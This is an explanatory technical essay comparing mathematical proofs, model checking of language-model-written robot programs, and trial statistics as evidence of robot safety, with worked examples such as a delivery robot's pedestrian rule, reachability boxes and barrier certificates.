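# Proof, model checking and trial data as evidence that a robot is safe

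## Two kinds of safety claim about a robot

A safety claim about a robot is a statement that the robot will not cause a certain kind of harm when people use it in a certain way. Developers support such claims with two main kinds of evidence. One is a mathematical proof that a model of the robot can never break a written rule. The other is statistical, a count of the trials in which the robot followed the rule or completed its task. Having one does not give a developer the other. The difference matters more now because it is hard to prove things about large neural networks, and a language model can write a new control program for every task.

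### What runs on the robot

Robots work in a loop. Sensors take measurements, software uses them to make a decision, motors carry it out, and the movement changes what the sensors pick up next. A small error therefore spreads. For example, a robot that turns three degrees too far takes its next picture from the wrong angle and uses that picture to choose its next move. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) treat a robot and its surroundings as a hybrid system, one that mixes separate decisions (brake, steer) with continuous physical motion. They argue that verifying either half alone misses part of the behaviour.

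A learned controller is a trained neural network that maps sensor readings, or an estimate of the robot's state, to actions. The most general kind at present is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the moka pot on the stove" and outputs motor commands directly. The rules that such a network follows are implicit in its numerical weights rather than written down by a person. Verification tools can handle only small networks with few inputs (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026, *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*), and vision-language-action models are far larger.

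A generated program is code, written by a language model, that calls the robot's perception and motion functions. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), credits a 2023 system, Code as Policies, with making the idea concrete. In that system, a language model wrote Python that called these functions and did some geometry. For the moka pot, the program might find the pot in the image, estimate its position, grasp the handle, lift, move above the burner, lower and release. An engineer can read all of these steps, and if the instruction changes to the left burner, editing one target may be enough.

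Many systems combine neural networks with readable code. HyMeS, described by Li and colleagues, uses a vision-language-action model for motor skills and code for the memory of earlier events. On a set of twelve memory tasks, the network alone succeeded 41.3% of the time and the combined system 60.1%. On a real arm, the rates were 25.7% and 57.1%. The combination complicates a safety argument because the readable code calls functions that are themselves neural networks.

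### A delivery robot and its rule

Consider a wheeled robot that carries parcels along pavements. A learned pedestrian detector takes a camera image and returns true or false. A learned motion controller turns the robot's estimated position and its next waypoint into wheel speeds. A generated program calls both and determines when the robot drives:

```
while not at_goal():
    if pedestrian_ahead():
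        stop()
        while pedestrian_ahead():
            wait()
        chime()
    drive()
```

Each call to `drive()` runs the motion controller for a fraction of a second. The robot has one rule: do not drive when a pedestrian is ahead. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things unfold over time, the rule becomes

G(pedestrian → X ¬drive)

The words "pedestrian" and "drive" are atomic propositions, simple statements that are true or false at each step. ¬ means "not" and the arrow means "if … then". X ("next") means that what follows it must hold one step later, and G ("globally") means that what follows it must hold at every step from now on. The whole formula means "at every step, if a pedestrian is ahead, then at the following step the robot does not drive". Without the G, the rule would apply only at the first step. Because of the X, the software has one step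 to react. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) gives this rule for a small outdoor robot, with "publish velocity" in place of the delivery robot's "drive".

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines two more operators that robot specifications often use. F, "eventually", requires something to hold now or at some later step. U, "until", requires one thing to hold at every step until another becomes true.

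The program above breaks its rule. Count each function call as one step, and suppose that the first pedestrian walks off and a second arrives while the robot is sounding its chime:

| Step | Program calls | Pedestrian ahead? | Drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `pedestrian_ahead()` | true | no |
| 2 | `stop()` | true | no |
| 3 | `pedestrian_ahead()` | false | no |
| 4 | `chime()` | true | no |
| 5 | `drive()` | true | yes |

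A pedestrian is present at step 4, and the program issues a drive command at step 5. Nothing the robot does afterwards can undo this violation, so logicians call the five steps a bad prefix. Yang and colleagues use bad prefixes to define a safety property as one whose violations all show up within some finite stretch of behaviour. Moving the chime above the waiting loop repairs the program, because every `drive()` then comes directly after a check that found nobody.

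"The parcel eventually arrives", written F delivered, is a different kind of requirement, called a progress property. Without a deadline, no finite recording can refute it, because the robot might still deliver the parcel after the recording ends. If the robot must deliver by a set time, a recording can refute the requirement by showing that the parcel had not arrived by then.

The rule's terms are ambiguous. In the formula, "pedestrian" refers to the detector's output and "drive" to a command in the code, but the public cares about an actual person and a moving machine. A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared rolls a little over a metre after the program stops issuing drive commands, and the formula remains true throughout.

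### All behaviours of a model, or a share of real runs

A proof has the form "for every behaviour of the model M, the specification φ holds". It covers rare behaviours as firmly as common ones, even if the model allows infinitely many. Mitsch and colleagues proved their results for symbolic speed limits, so one proof covers any maximum speed an engineer later fills in. A field test would run one version of the software at a particular speed, such as 2 metres per second. For a learned controller, the usual method is to compute a region that contains every state the robot can reach and show that nothing in the region is unsafe.

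To measure a success rate, a developer picks a distribution of situations (routes, weather, crowds), draws situations from it, runs the robot in them, and has a person, rule or model judge whether each run passes. The aim is to estimate p, the probability that a run drawn in this way passes. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a study of robot memory, describes a common version of the protocol in which each run is an independent pass-or-fail trial, an operator resets and randomises the real scene before every run, and p is estimated as s/n, where s is the number of passes in n runs. This estimate is attractive because it needs no model of the physics, but it does need a stated distribution and a confidence bound to show how far s/n may lie from p.

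The delivery robot could satisfy either claim and fail the other. If a second pedestrian steps out during the chime on one delivery in a thousand, the faulty program completes 99.9% of deliveries without a violation. A claim of "at least 99%" is then true, but a claim that the program never breaks the rule is false, because one bad prefix is enough to refute it. A hundred test deliveries would probably not reveal the fault, since they have about a 90% chance of containing no violation. Yet a fleet making ten thousand deliveries a day would produce about ten violations a day.

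The repaired program's code can be proved to obey the formula. But suppose the detector misses people in dark coats at dusk, and on one dusk delivery in twenty the robot drives towards someone it has not detected. The proof is still valid, because the proposition "pedestrian" is false on those occasions. Yet only 95% of dusk deliveries are safe, and the requirement is 99%.

A proof about a model carries over to the street only if every behaviour of the real robot is also a behaviour of the model. The true rate of violations would then be zero for any distribution of situations. Formal verification cannot itself establish that this condition holds. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that it can show that a model is free of bugs but not that the model is realistic. Testing, they add, can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. The computer scientist Donald Knuth raised the same worry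 in a 1977 memo about a data structure, which he recalls in *Frequently Asked Questions*: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

*LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports both proofs and trial results for a robot manipulation system. A language model writes down the conditions that a valid action must meet, a solver proposes an action, and the proof assistant Lean can confirm that the action meets every condition for all the object positions and weights that the measurements allow. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 two-armed tasks, the robot executed only plans that had passed Lean's proof checker, and it succeeded in 73.8% of 420 runs. The scoring also counts a run as a failure when no plan passes and the robot does nothing, so the 26.2% failure rate does not measure how often proofs went wrong. Fan and colleagues list what a proof leaves open: whether the measured ranges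 contain the true scene, whether the robot follows its commands, whether the conditions hold between the checked points of a motion, and whether contact obeys the assumed physics.

Model checking a generated program lies between the other two kinds of evidence. It explores every path through the code, including the one in which a second pedestrian arrives during the chime, so like a proof it covers every case within its model. It also examines the code that will run, whereas a proof about motion may concern an idealised controller. However, it drastically simplifies everything outside the code. The method of Yang and colleagues represents the detector as a symbol that may switch between true and false at any step, and a motion command as another symbol. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023), acknowledges that the check implicitly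 assumes every action succeeds. For the delivery robot, the rule about real people would follow from three statements: whenever a person is ahead, the detector returns true; whenever the detector returns true, the program issues no drive command at the next step; and whenever the program issues no drive command, the robot is still. Model checking establishes the second statement, but the first is false if the detector misses a person, and the third is false because the robot takes some distance to brake.

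### Finishing the task is not the same as staying safe

Robotics papers mostly report task success, which readers can easily mistake for safety. Several benchmarks published in 2026 measured the two separately. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replayed simulated runs of 24 vision-language-action models and checked them against limits on contact force, how far the arm pushed other objects, the tilt of whatever it was carrying, and several other hazards. Fifteen models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but each still broke a limit in 18–28% of runs. In simulated kitchens, 38–56% of each model's *successful* runs included a violation. A more successful model could also be less safe. GR00T-N1.7's success rate on tabletop tasks was 24.8 percentage points higher than the older OpenVLA-7B's, but it was safe in 72.0% of runs, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B.

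These numbers depend on the chosen limits. Pushing a nearby object more than 5 millimetres counts as a violation, and so does exceeding the 200-newton limit on contact force by 1 newton. The scenes contain no people. The authors describe their safety rate as compliance with the chosen clauses, and it does not measure how often injuries or breakages occur. Under any reasonable limits, a test for task completion does not check for this kind of event.

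A violation rate also depends on its denominator. In *SafeStage* (2026), which tested four models, 23.90% of all runs completed the task while violating the safety requirement, but 70.84% of successful runs were unsafe. The figures differ because only about a third of the runs succeeded. The rate also depends on how often a rule applies, since a delivery robot that meets no pedestrians on its test route will score perfectly on the pedestrian rule. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by dividing violations by the number of events that bring a rule into play, such as a grasp or a release. For the delivery robot, the equivalent is violations per pedestrian encountered, which is harder to make look good than violations per delivery.

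A robot can also be safe but useless. A program that never calls `drive()` satisfies G(pedestrian → X ¬drive) and will pass model checking. *MANIGUARD* (2026), another manipulation benchmark, sorts runs into four classes by task success and safety. It warns that robots which never engage with the task inflate the "safe but unsuccessful" class, and it also reports how often the robot engaged. When robots move among people, this failure is called the freezing robot problem. In a dense enough crowd, the planner judges every path unsafe and the robot stops. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one study in which outright freezing began at 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which performance had already worsened threefold between 0.2 and 0.55.

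Standing still can also cause harm. Mitsch and colleagues distinguish passive safety, which requires that the robot is never moving when a collision happens, from a stricter "passive friendly" version, which also requires it to leave others enough room to avoid hitting it. A passively safe delivery robot may halt in a cycle lane in front of a cyclist who can no longer brake in time. The stricter version rules that out, but it relies on assumptions about how quickly others react and how hard they can brake. Neither version guarantees that a parcel is delivered, so Mitsch and colleagues proved progress separately, setting out conditions under which a robot that obeys the safety rules can still reach its goal and get through an intersection. The delivery robot also needs a separate proof of progress. F delivered cannot hold if someone stands in front of the robot forever, so any proof of it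 has to assume that pedestrians eventually move on.

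## Proofs about learned controllers

To prove that the delivery robot's learned motion controller never steers it into a wall, an engineer has to analyze the network and the robot's motion together, because each wheel command changes the position from which the network computes the next command.

Early proofs about such networks did not model movement. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver for questions about neural networks, and applied it to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had compressed the system's large lookup table into 45 networks of 300 hidden units each. Each network took five numbers, including the distance and heading of the other aircraft, and scored five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a hard turn. Reluplex searches a stated range of inputs for one that produces a forbidden output, such as "clear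 of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. If no such input exists, the property holds for the whole range. Corsi and colleagues note that this kind of search is NP-complete, so the time that every known method needs can grow extremely fast as the network gets larger.

Even a complete answer covers only one decision at a time. Two aircraft can still collide after a series of turns that each made sense, so ruling out a collision requires a proof about the closed loop.

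### Pushing a box around the loop

The usual method follows a whole set of states at once. Take a robot driving towards a wall. Its state consists of its distance from the wall and its speed, and every half second a network picks a braking rate. The engineer begins with a box containing every state in which the robot might start: 3.0 to 3.2 metres away, at 1.4 to 1.5 metres per second. A bounding tool works through the network layer by layer and returns limits on its output that hold for every state in the box, here a braking rate between 0.8 and 1.0 metres per second squared. The equations of motion turn the box and these limits into a new box, which contains every state the robot could be in half a second later. The cycle then repeats from the new box. If the limits on the braking rate stay the same, two rounds give:

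| Time | Distance from wall (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.000–3.200 | 1.4–1.5 |
| 0.5 s | 2.350–2.625 | 0.9–1.1 |
| 1.0 s | 1.900–2.300 | 0.4–0.7 |

After each round, the engineer tests whether the box overlaps the unsafe set, which here means any distance below zero. The test must also cover the time between two network decisions, or a fast robot could pass through a thin obstacle without any box touching it. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) compute a second enclosure for each step, a "tube" containing every state the robot passes through during that step. If no tube touches the unsafe set during the first 200 steps, no run of the model is unsafe during those steps.

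An overlap is harder to interpret because the boxes contain states that no run visits. It may indicate a real danger or only an overestimate in the calculation. Kresse and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide exactly which states are reachable for sufficiently general hybrid systems. Practical tools therefore produce some false alarms.

The calculation can also run in reverse, from the unsafe set back to every state that might lead into it. If none of these is a starting state, the robot is safe. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) combine both directions in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. They explain that working backwards through a neural network is difficult, and that nonlinear motion makes it harder.

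### Why the boxes grow

In the table, the range of distances doubles within a second and the range of speeds triples. The real robot may behave far more predictably. Suppose the network brakes at 0.8 when the speed is 1.4 and at 1.0 when the speed is 1.5, with braking increasing linearly in between. After half a second, every run has a speed of exactly 1.0 metre per second. The box gives 0.9 to 1.1 because the calculation allows the fastest start to occur with the weakest braking, which never happens with this network. The next round starts from this inflated box, so the error compounds.

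One remedy is to carry formulas through the calculation instead of plain limits. If the tool records the braking rate as 0.8 + 2(v − 1.4), the speed after half a second is v − 0.5 × (0.8 + 2(v − 1.4)). The terms in v cancel and leave 1.0. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses a version of this idea called a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error.

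Real networks are not linear, so some error always remains. For a neural controller flying a simulated quadrotor, Shen and Chou compared the volume of their enclosures with the volume that sampled runs filled. The median ratio was 1.9 over the basic time horizon and 18.6 over a horizon five times as long. These figures leave out the 42% of trajectories whose enclosures became infinite. Cutting the starting box into eight pieces and following each piece separately reduced the long-horizon ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24%. But the amount of computation grows quickly with more cuts, since halving the box along all 12 of a quadrotor's state variables produces 4,096 pieces.

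### Guarantees without a time limit

A proof that covers 200 steps doesn't show that the robot is safe at step 201. The guarantee can be extended to unlimited time if every state the robot can reach at step k + 1 lies inside the set for step k, because the robot then stays inside that set at every later step. Kresse and colleagues certify a controller for unlimited time when this happens and no tube up to that point has touched the unsafe set. The simplest case is a robot that brakes to a halt and stays there, because its stationary state leads only to itself.

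A barrier certificate can reach the same conclusion without following the robot step by step. It is a function B that assigns a number to each state x, and it must meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ 0 at every state, where π(x) is the controller's action and f gives the rate at which the state then changes. In words, B never increases as the robot moves.

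Every run starts at or below zero and cannot climb, so it never enters an unsafe state.

The hard part is finding B. Engineers can derive it from physics for a simple robot, but for a complicated one researchers often train a second neural network to serve as B. Training pushes this network towards meeting the conditions at sampled states, but the conditions apply to every state, and B may rise somewhere between the samples. A learned certificate is therefore a conjecture until a verifier has checked all three conditions over the whole region, with the controller included. If the verifier finds a state that violates a condition, the developers can add that state to the training data and try again. As Kresse and colleagues describe it, a certificate replaces reasoning about whole trajectories with checks on single steps, but someone has to construct the certificate and then verify it.

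### One robot, two floors

For a braking robot, the certificate fits on one line. Suppose the delivery robot is indoors, driving at 1.5 metres per second. It takes 0.2 seconds to react to an obstacle and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It rolls 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 metres before the brakes act and 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.125 metres afterwards, so it needs 1.425 metres to stop. From the moment the brakes act, the function

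B(d, v) = v²/2 − d

meets all three conditions, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed. A robot that starts braking with at least 1.125 metres left has B ≤ 0. In an unsafe state d is negative, so B is positive. While the robot brakes, v²/2 shrinks exactly as fast as d, so B stays constant.

On a second, more slippery floor, the robot brakes at only 0.6 metres per second squared. It still rolls 0.3 metres before the brakes act, but braking now takes 1.5² / (2 × 0.6) = 1.875 metres, for a total of 2.175. As the robot brakes, v²/2 shrinks at a rate of 0.6v while d shrinks at a rate of v, so B rises at 0.4v and the third condition fails. A robot that detects the obstacle from 1.425 metres away, which was enough to stop on the first floor, hits it at about 0.95 metres per second. The proof is still correct for the first floor but does not apply to the second.

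An engineer can redo the proof for every braking rate of 0.6 or more. One proof then covers both floors, but it requires an extra 0.75 metres of clear space that the robot does not need on the better floor. Someone still has to measure the floors, and if a spill cuts the braking rate to 0.5, the proof again no longer applies.

### Repairing controllers that fail

When verification fails, the developer still doesn't know whether the controller is dangerous. Kresse and colleagues present ReachECO, a procedure that edits the controller until the proof succeeds.

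Blocking the last action before a violation is often useless, because a car may already be going too fast for any braking to help. ReachECO therefore works backwards in time. When a box fails the safety test, the procedure tries other actions from that box. If none of them leads to safety, it goes back one step and tries other actions there, checking one step further ahead. When it has shown that every available action from a state ends in a violation, it adds that state to the states to avoid. Two fixes may require different actions in the same situation, so a constraint solver looks for one controller that satisfies all the fixes. Verification then restarts from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

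The experiments use an unusual controller that passes coarsely rounded inputs through small logic tables instead of multiplying them by real-valued weights. The rounding divides the state space into a finite number of cells, and the controller issues one fixed action in each. Bounding the network's output is normally a large source of error, but here it only requires looking up the action. A repair can also change the action in chosen cells without changing the rest.

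Kresse and colleagues tried the method on three simulated tasks. In adaptive cruise control, a car must avoid hitting the car ahead, which drives at constant speed. In docking, a spacecraft approaches a target under a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer. In the third, a car on a flat plane steers around two obstacles to a goal.

| Controller | Simulated runs without a violation, before repair | First verification | Repair | Total time |
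|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (five controllers) | 66.6–87.8% | all failed | new action in 8.2% of states, on average | about 2 s |
| Docking 1 | 100% | failed | 5 cells | 15 min |
| Docking 2 | 100% | passed | none | 23 min |
| Docking 3 | 75.9% | failed | 3,309 cells | 65 min |
| 2D car | 100% | failed | 39 cells | 42 s |

All the repaired controllers passed verification. The cruise-control proofs hold for unlimited time, and the docking proofs hold until the spacecraft docks. Repair also raised the cruise controllers' mean reward from 2,434 to 3,861, and none of them crashed in 1,000 simulated runs each.

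Simulation and proof can give different results, as they did for the 2D car. None of its 1,000 sampled runs had a violation, yet its enclosure overlapped the unsafe set at the third step. Some of the cells ReachECO changed lie in regions the sampled runs almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the original controller had a rare, real fault there or the enclosure was too loose.

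For Docking 2, the proof and the simulations disagree in the other direction. The controller passed verification unchanged, but when simulated runs began on a circle 130 metres from the dock, 4.4% of them broke the speed limit. Both results are correct, because the proof covers only a region of starting positions and speeds, and the violations came from starts outside it. Quoting the certificate without that region would make the controller seem safer than it is.

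How long a repair takes depends heavily on what the developers already know. Repairing the cruise-control controller took about two seconds because they supplied a formula for the states in which a crash is unavoidable. In a smaller version of the task, repair took 3 seconds with the formula and 163 seconds when ReachECO had no formula and didn't collect such states as it ran. Conventional retraining did worse. Retraining on the failures that verification found eventually produced certified controllers, but it changed the action in 96.9% of states. Fine-tuning with a safety reward didn't remove the collisions in any of five attempts.

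The model behind the cruise-control proofs allows a relative braking rate of 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the car then needs only 2 metres to avoid a collision. It would need 25 metres at 8 metres per second squared, which is closer to what a road car can manage on dry asphalt. The model also assumes that the car ahead never brakes. The proofs show that the repair method works on its benchmark, but they don't apply to a road car.

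### A 99.2% safety rate and an 8% collision rate

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies bounds on a neural network's outputs to a physical robot. The researchers trained a controller to drive among obstacles, with a constraint on its worst runs, and then computed guaranteed limits on its speed and turning commands when each input could be off by up to 0.01. They simulated nine combinations of commands, covering the extremes and midpoints of these limits, for one control interval each. A state counted as safe if none of the nine led to a collision, and the "safety rate" is the share of visited states that passed this test.

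The proof covers only the limits on the commands. He et al. state that the collision check is a sampled test of one time step and does not prove that the closed loop is safe. In 500 physical trials, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot had a safety rate of 99.2% but collided in 8.0% of trials. Both figures can be true because the safety rate is measured over individual moments, while the collision rate is measured over whole runs. Even in the runs that ended in a collision, 91.0% of states counted as safe.

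The verified safety rate was also a poor guide to how often the robot would collide. Between simulation and the laboratory, collisions rose from 1.7% to 8.0% of runs, while the safety rate went from 99.1% to 99.2%. Although the new controller did best on both measures, the safety rate did not rank the simulated controllers reliably. One trained without any safety constraint scored 98.4% and collided in 15.0% of runs, whereas one trained to limit its average safety cost scored 97.4% but collided in 4.0%.

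### How far closed-loop proofs reach

Network size is the tightest limit. He and colleagues used hidden layers of only 26 units so that the tool could bound the networks' outputs, and each state still took 2.5 seconds to check. The check is therefore useful after training but far too slow to run inside a control loop.

The number of state variables also matters, though less predictably, and the structure of the motion can matter more. The three repair tasks have two to four variables. Shen and Chou handled 72 in a model of six coupled quadrotors, computing enclosures for two seconds of flight in about 0.2 seconds. In position, these were on average only 1.37 times as wide as the sampled range. Results were looser for a ten-jointed arm with 40 variables, which moved for only one second. Along one axis, the enclosure for the position of its tip was almost twice as wide as the sampled range.

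Controllers that rely on cameras are even harder to verify, because verification needs a mathematical description of every component in the loop, and no exact equation gives the image that a camera will record on a given street. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera in the proof with a trained network that produces an image from the robot's state. The result then depends on how closely those images match a real camera's. Current methods could verify the delivery robot's motion controller, since its inputs are a handful of numbers, but not its pedestrian detector. Nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so the detector has no specification to verify it against.

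Large vision-language-action models combine all of these difficulties. Corsi and colleagues work around them with a system called FEARL. A large model processes the image and the instruction and passes a short list of numbers to a small network, which also receives readings from safety sensors such as a laser scanner and chooses the final action. The small network has two layers of 32 units, so a tool can analyse it. The tool checks rules of the form "when the sensor readings lie in this region, never choose these actions". The rules must hold for every list of numbers that the large model could send, so a hallucination in the large model cannot invalidate the result.

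In a version built on SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model, the tool certified 91.2% of the small network's input space. The guarantee is statistical, with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region breaks a rule. A safety filter handles the remaining inputs while the robot runs. This is not a closed-loop proof about a large model, because the analysis does not examine the large model and each rule links one sensor reading to one action without following the robot's motion. The 91.2% is also a share of possible inputs by volume, so a robot may spend much of its time in the other 8.8%.

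All of these methods need accurate equations of motion, and for many robots those equations are learned from data. Shen and Chou say their planning guarantees hold for the learned dynamics, and they suggest adding measured bounds on the model's error. They list contact as an open difficulty, because forces change abruptly when a robot touches something. Proofs are therefore better suited to robots that steer around objects than to robots that pick them up.

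### Rounding errors

A proof usually treats the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, because the format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. The same sum in a different order, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, comes to 1. A network adds long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once.

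In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier can correctly bound a network's outputs in exact real-number arithmetic and still miss outputs of the deployed network. They built image classifiers that work properly under one kind of computer arithmetic and fail under another. Every verifier they tested missed the fault in at least some of these networks.

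They designed those classifiers to deceive, and they did not test robot controllers. In an ordinary controller, rounding usually changes a wheel speed by far less than sensor noise does. Rounding matters when a proof leaves almost no margin, when a tiny difference switches the controller from one discrete action to another, or when a developer obtains a network from someone with a reason to sabotage it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that the discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that neural-network verifiers produce.

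That paper belongs to a line of work that verifies the network as a program, usually written in C, with the order and precision of each operation spelled out. The files in which developers normally exchange networks leave out these details. Szász and colleagues expect a sound check to need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly. A closed-loop proof can instead widen the limits on the network's output by the largest possible rounding error before pushing the box through the equations of motion. This is feasible because textbook error bounds for sums hold for any order of addition, but it makes the boxes grow faster.

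The controllers in the repair study largely avoid the problem. They compute with logic tables and whole numbers, so a chip would execute, bit for bit, the function that Kresse and colleagues verify.

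## Model checking of programs written by language models

A model checker can follow every branch and loop of a generated program, but it has to replace the neural networks and machinery behind calls such as `pedestrian_ahead()` and `drive()` with something simpler. Methods differ mainly in what they use as the replacement.

### From program text to automaton

Yang and colleagues gave a language model a list of the functions available on a small outdoor robot and asked for a program to "turn right at a 90-degree intersection". Different random seeds produced two programs. One of them stops for a pedestrian and then drives on without looking again. Its fault comes down to three lines:

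```
if pedestrian_observed():
    stop()
velocity_publisher()
```

An ordinary parser first turns the text into a syntax tree, which records that `stop()` is inside the `if` block and that `velocity_publisher()` comes after the block. Fixed rules, one for each keyword, then turn the tree into a finite automaton, a diagram with a limited number of states and arrows between them. In simplified form, this program has four states: *check*, *stop*, *publish velocity* and *finished*. An arrow leads from *check* to *stop* if the sensor reports a pedestrian, and from *check* straight to *publish velocity* otherwise. The only arrow out of *stop* leads to *publish velocity*.

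The sensor gets an automaton of its own, with one state for "pedestrian" and one for "nobody". Arrows connect each state to the other and to itself, so any reading can follow any other. Combining the two automata gives 4 × 2 = 8 states, each pairing a place in the program with a sensor reading. The model checker NuSMV then searches for a run that breaks the rule G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity). Any run longer than eight steps has to repeat a combined state, so searching this small diagram covers runs of every length. The search finds this counterexample:

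| Step | Place in program | Sensor | True propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | check | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| 2 | stop | pedestrian | pedestrian, stop |
| 3 | publish velocity | nobody | publish velocity |

A pedestrian is in view at step 2 and the robot drives at step 3, which breaks the rule whatever the sensor detects by then. Changing `if` to `while` fixes the three lines, because the program then returns to *check* after every stop. The language model's other program passed model checking. Yang and colleagues ran both programs on the physical robot, and the faulty one drove while a pedestrian was in view.

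A second demonstration used an indoor robot that had to fetch a backpack and could ask people for help. The rule allowed it to ask only when both a person and the backpack were in the room. Model checking produced a counterexample in which someone answers "no" and walks off with the backpack, and the robot asks the next person without checking that the backpack is still there. A tester would have to think of that situation to stage it.

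The converter handles only the program structures for which it has a rule. It also drops variable assignments irrelevant to the specification and reduces calls such as `go_to(...)` to a single proposition, "go", without their arguments. An alternative is to let a language model write the formal model too. *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 Python programs to test this ability. Li and colleagues mention a case study in which GPT-5 usually produced formal models with correct syntax, but whether the models had the correct meaning remained unresolved. Fixed rules are less flexible, but people can inspect them once and reuse them for every program.

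### Sensors that can report anything

With n true-or-false sensors, the sensor model has 2ⁿ states and 4ⁿ arrows. Three sensors, for pedestrians, cars and stop signs, give 8 states and 64 arrows. The model contains every possible sequence of readings, so nobody has to estimate how often pedestrians appear or how long they stay. A program that passes the check therefore obeys the rule for every sequence, including those in which the detector is wrong.

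This method can produce false alarms. Suppose a program checks for cars, then checks for pedestrians, then drives. If each check takes one step, the model allows a car to appear during the pedestrian check, and the program breaks the rule about cars. On a real robot the two checks may be a few milliseconds apart, but the model doesn't represent how long a step lasts, so it treats that gap the same as a chime that lasts several seconds. A programmer can get the program to pass the check by testing both sensors in one condition, although this makes almost no difference on the street.

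Engineers who know the surroundings well can build a tighter model. Long before language models wrote robot code, *Model Checking Industrial Robot Systems*, by Weißmann, Bedenk and colleagues, described a compiler that turns the programs of Audi's car-body robots into input for the model checker SPIN. The researchers also modelled the central controller, which must give a robot permission before it locks an area of shared floor space. They reduced each movement to the number of its target position and took from the factory's 3D plans a list of position pairs in which two robots might collide.

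In a welding station with nine robots, the checker found a deadlock in under a second. Two robots each requested two permissions without waiting for the first to arrive, so if each received one, both waited forever. After a correction, the checker explored all 25 to 31 million transitions in about two minutes and found no further fault. Setting up the model took about three hours of work. This was possible because the factory has a fixed layout with a list of numbered positions, which a pavement lacks.

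### Joining verified programs

A long task may need several programs in a row, and checking the whole sequence takes more computation than checking its parts. Yang and colleagues therefore prove a theorem about joining programs. Let P₁ and P₂ be the automata of two programs, each already combined with the sensor model, and let L(q) be the set of propositions that are true in state q. The theorem makes two assumptions:

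1. P₁ and P₂ each satisfy the safety rule.
2. Take any history h that has not broken the rule, and any arrow that joins a state q of P₁ to a starting state q′ of P₂. Then h followed by L(q) and L(q′) has not broken the rule either.

If both assumptions hold, the joined program satisfies the rule. The accompanying text is less precise, since it states that safety holds "regardless of the orders" in which the programs run and does not repeat the second assumption.

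The second assumption can be false even when both programs pass on their own. For example, a program called *wait at kerb* might end with the robot stopped and a pedestrian in view, while another, *pull away*, has "publish velocity" in its first state, then stops and looks around. *Wait at kerb* passes because it never drives. *Pull away* passes because no step comes before its first one, so no pedestrian can have been in view one step earlier. Run in sequence, they produce {pedestrian, stop} followed by {publish velocity}, which breaks the rule at the join because the robot drives one step after a pedestrian was in view. The theorem gives no guarantee for this pair, so someone has to check each join.

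The published converter happens to prevent this fault. It starts every program with an empty state, before any function call. The sensor may report a pedestrian during that state, so a program that then drives without reading the sensor fails its own check and never reaches the joining stage.

An empty first state doesn't help when a rule depends on what happened more than one step earlier. Suppose the delivery robot must never drive once it has opened its parcel hatch: G(open hatch → G ¬drive). A *hand over* program opens the hatch and ends there. A *next address* program starts with the empty state and then drives. *Hand over* never drives, and *next address* never opens the hatch, so both pass. The second assumption also holds, because neither of the two states at the join contains a drive command. Yet the joined program opens the hatch, passes through the empty state and then drives with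 the hatch open.

The theorem as stated is therefore false for some safety rules. Its proof covers violations inside the first program, at the join and inside the second program, but this violation runs from the end of the first program into the middle of the second. Every rule that Yang and colleagues tested concerns a single step or two neighbouring steps, and the theorem is correct for such rules. For a rule that depends on steps further back, a developer can check the joined program directly, or check *next address* again with "hatch open" as a possible starting condition.

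### Training a language model on programs that pass

The checker can also produce training data. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that newer models have since overtaken, for programs that carry out random driving tasks, such as going straight for 10 metres. They kept the programs that satisfied three rules, about pedestrians, cars and needless stops, and fine-tuned the model on 100 pairs of a task and a passing program, none of them labelled by a person.

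They then tested the fine-tuned model on separate driving tasks for the same outdoor robot. The probability that a program satisfied the rules rose by more than 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent. The original model did equally well when its prompt included one worked example.

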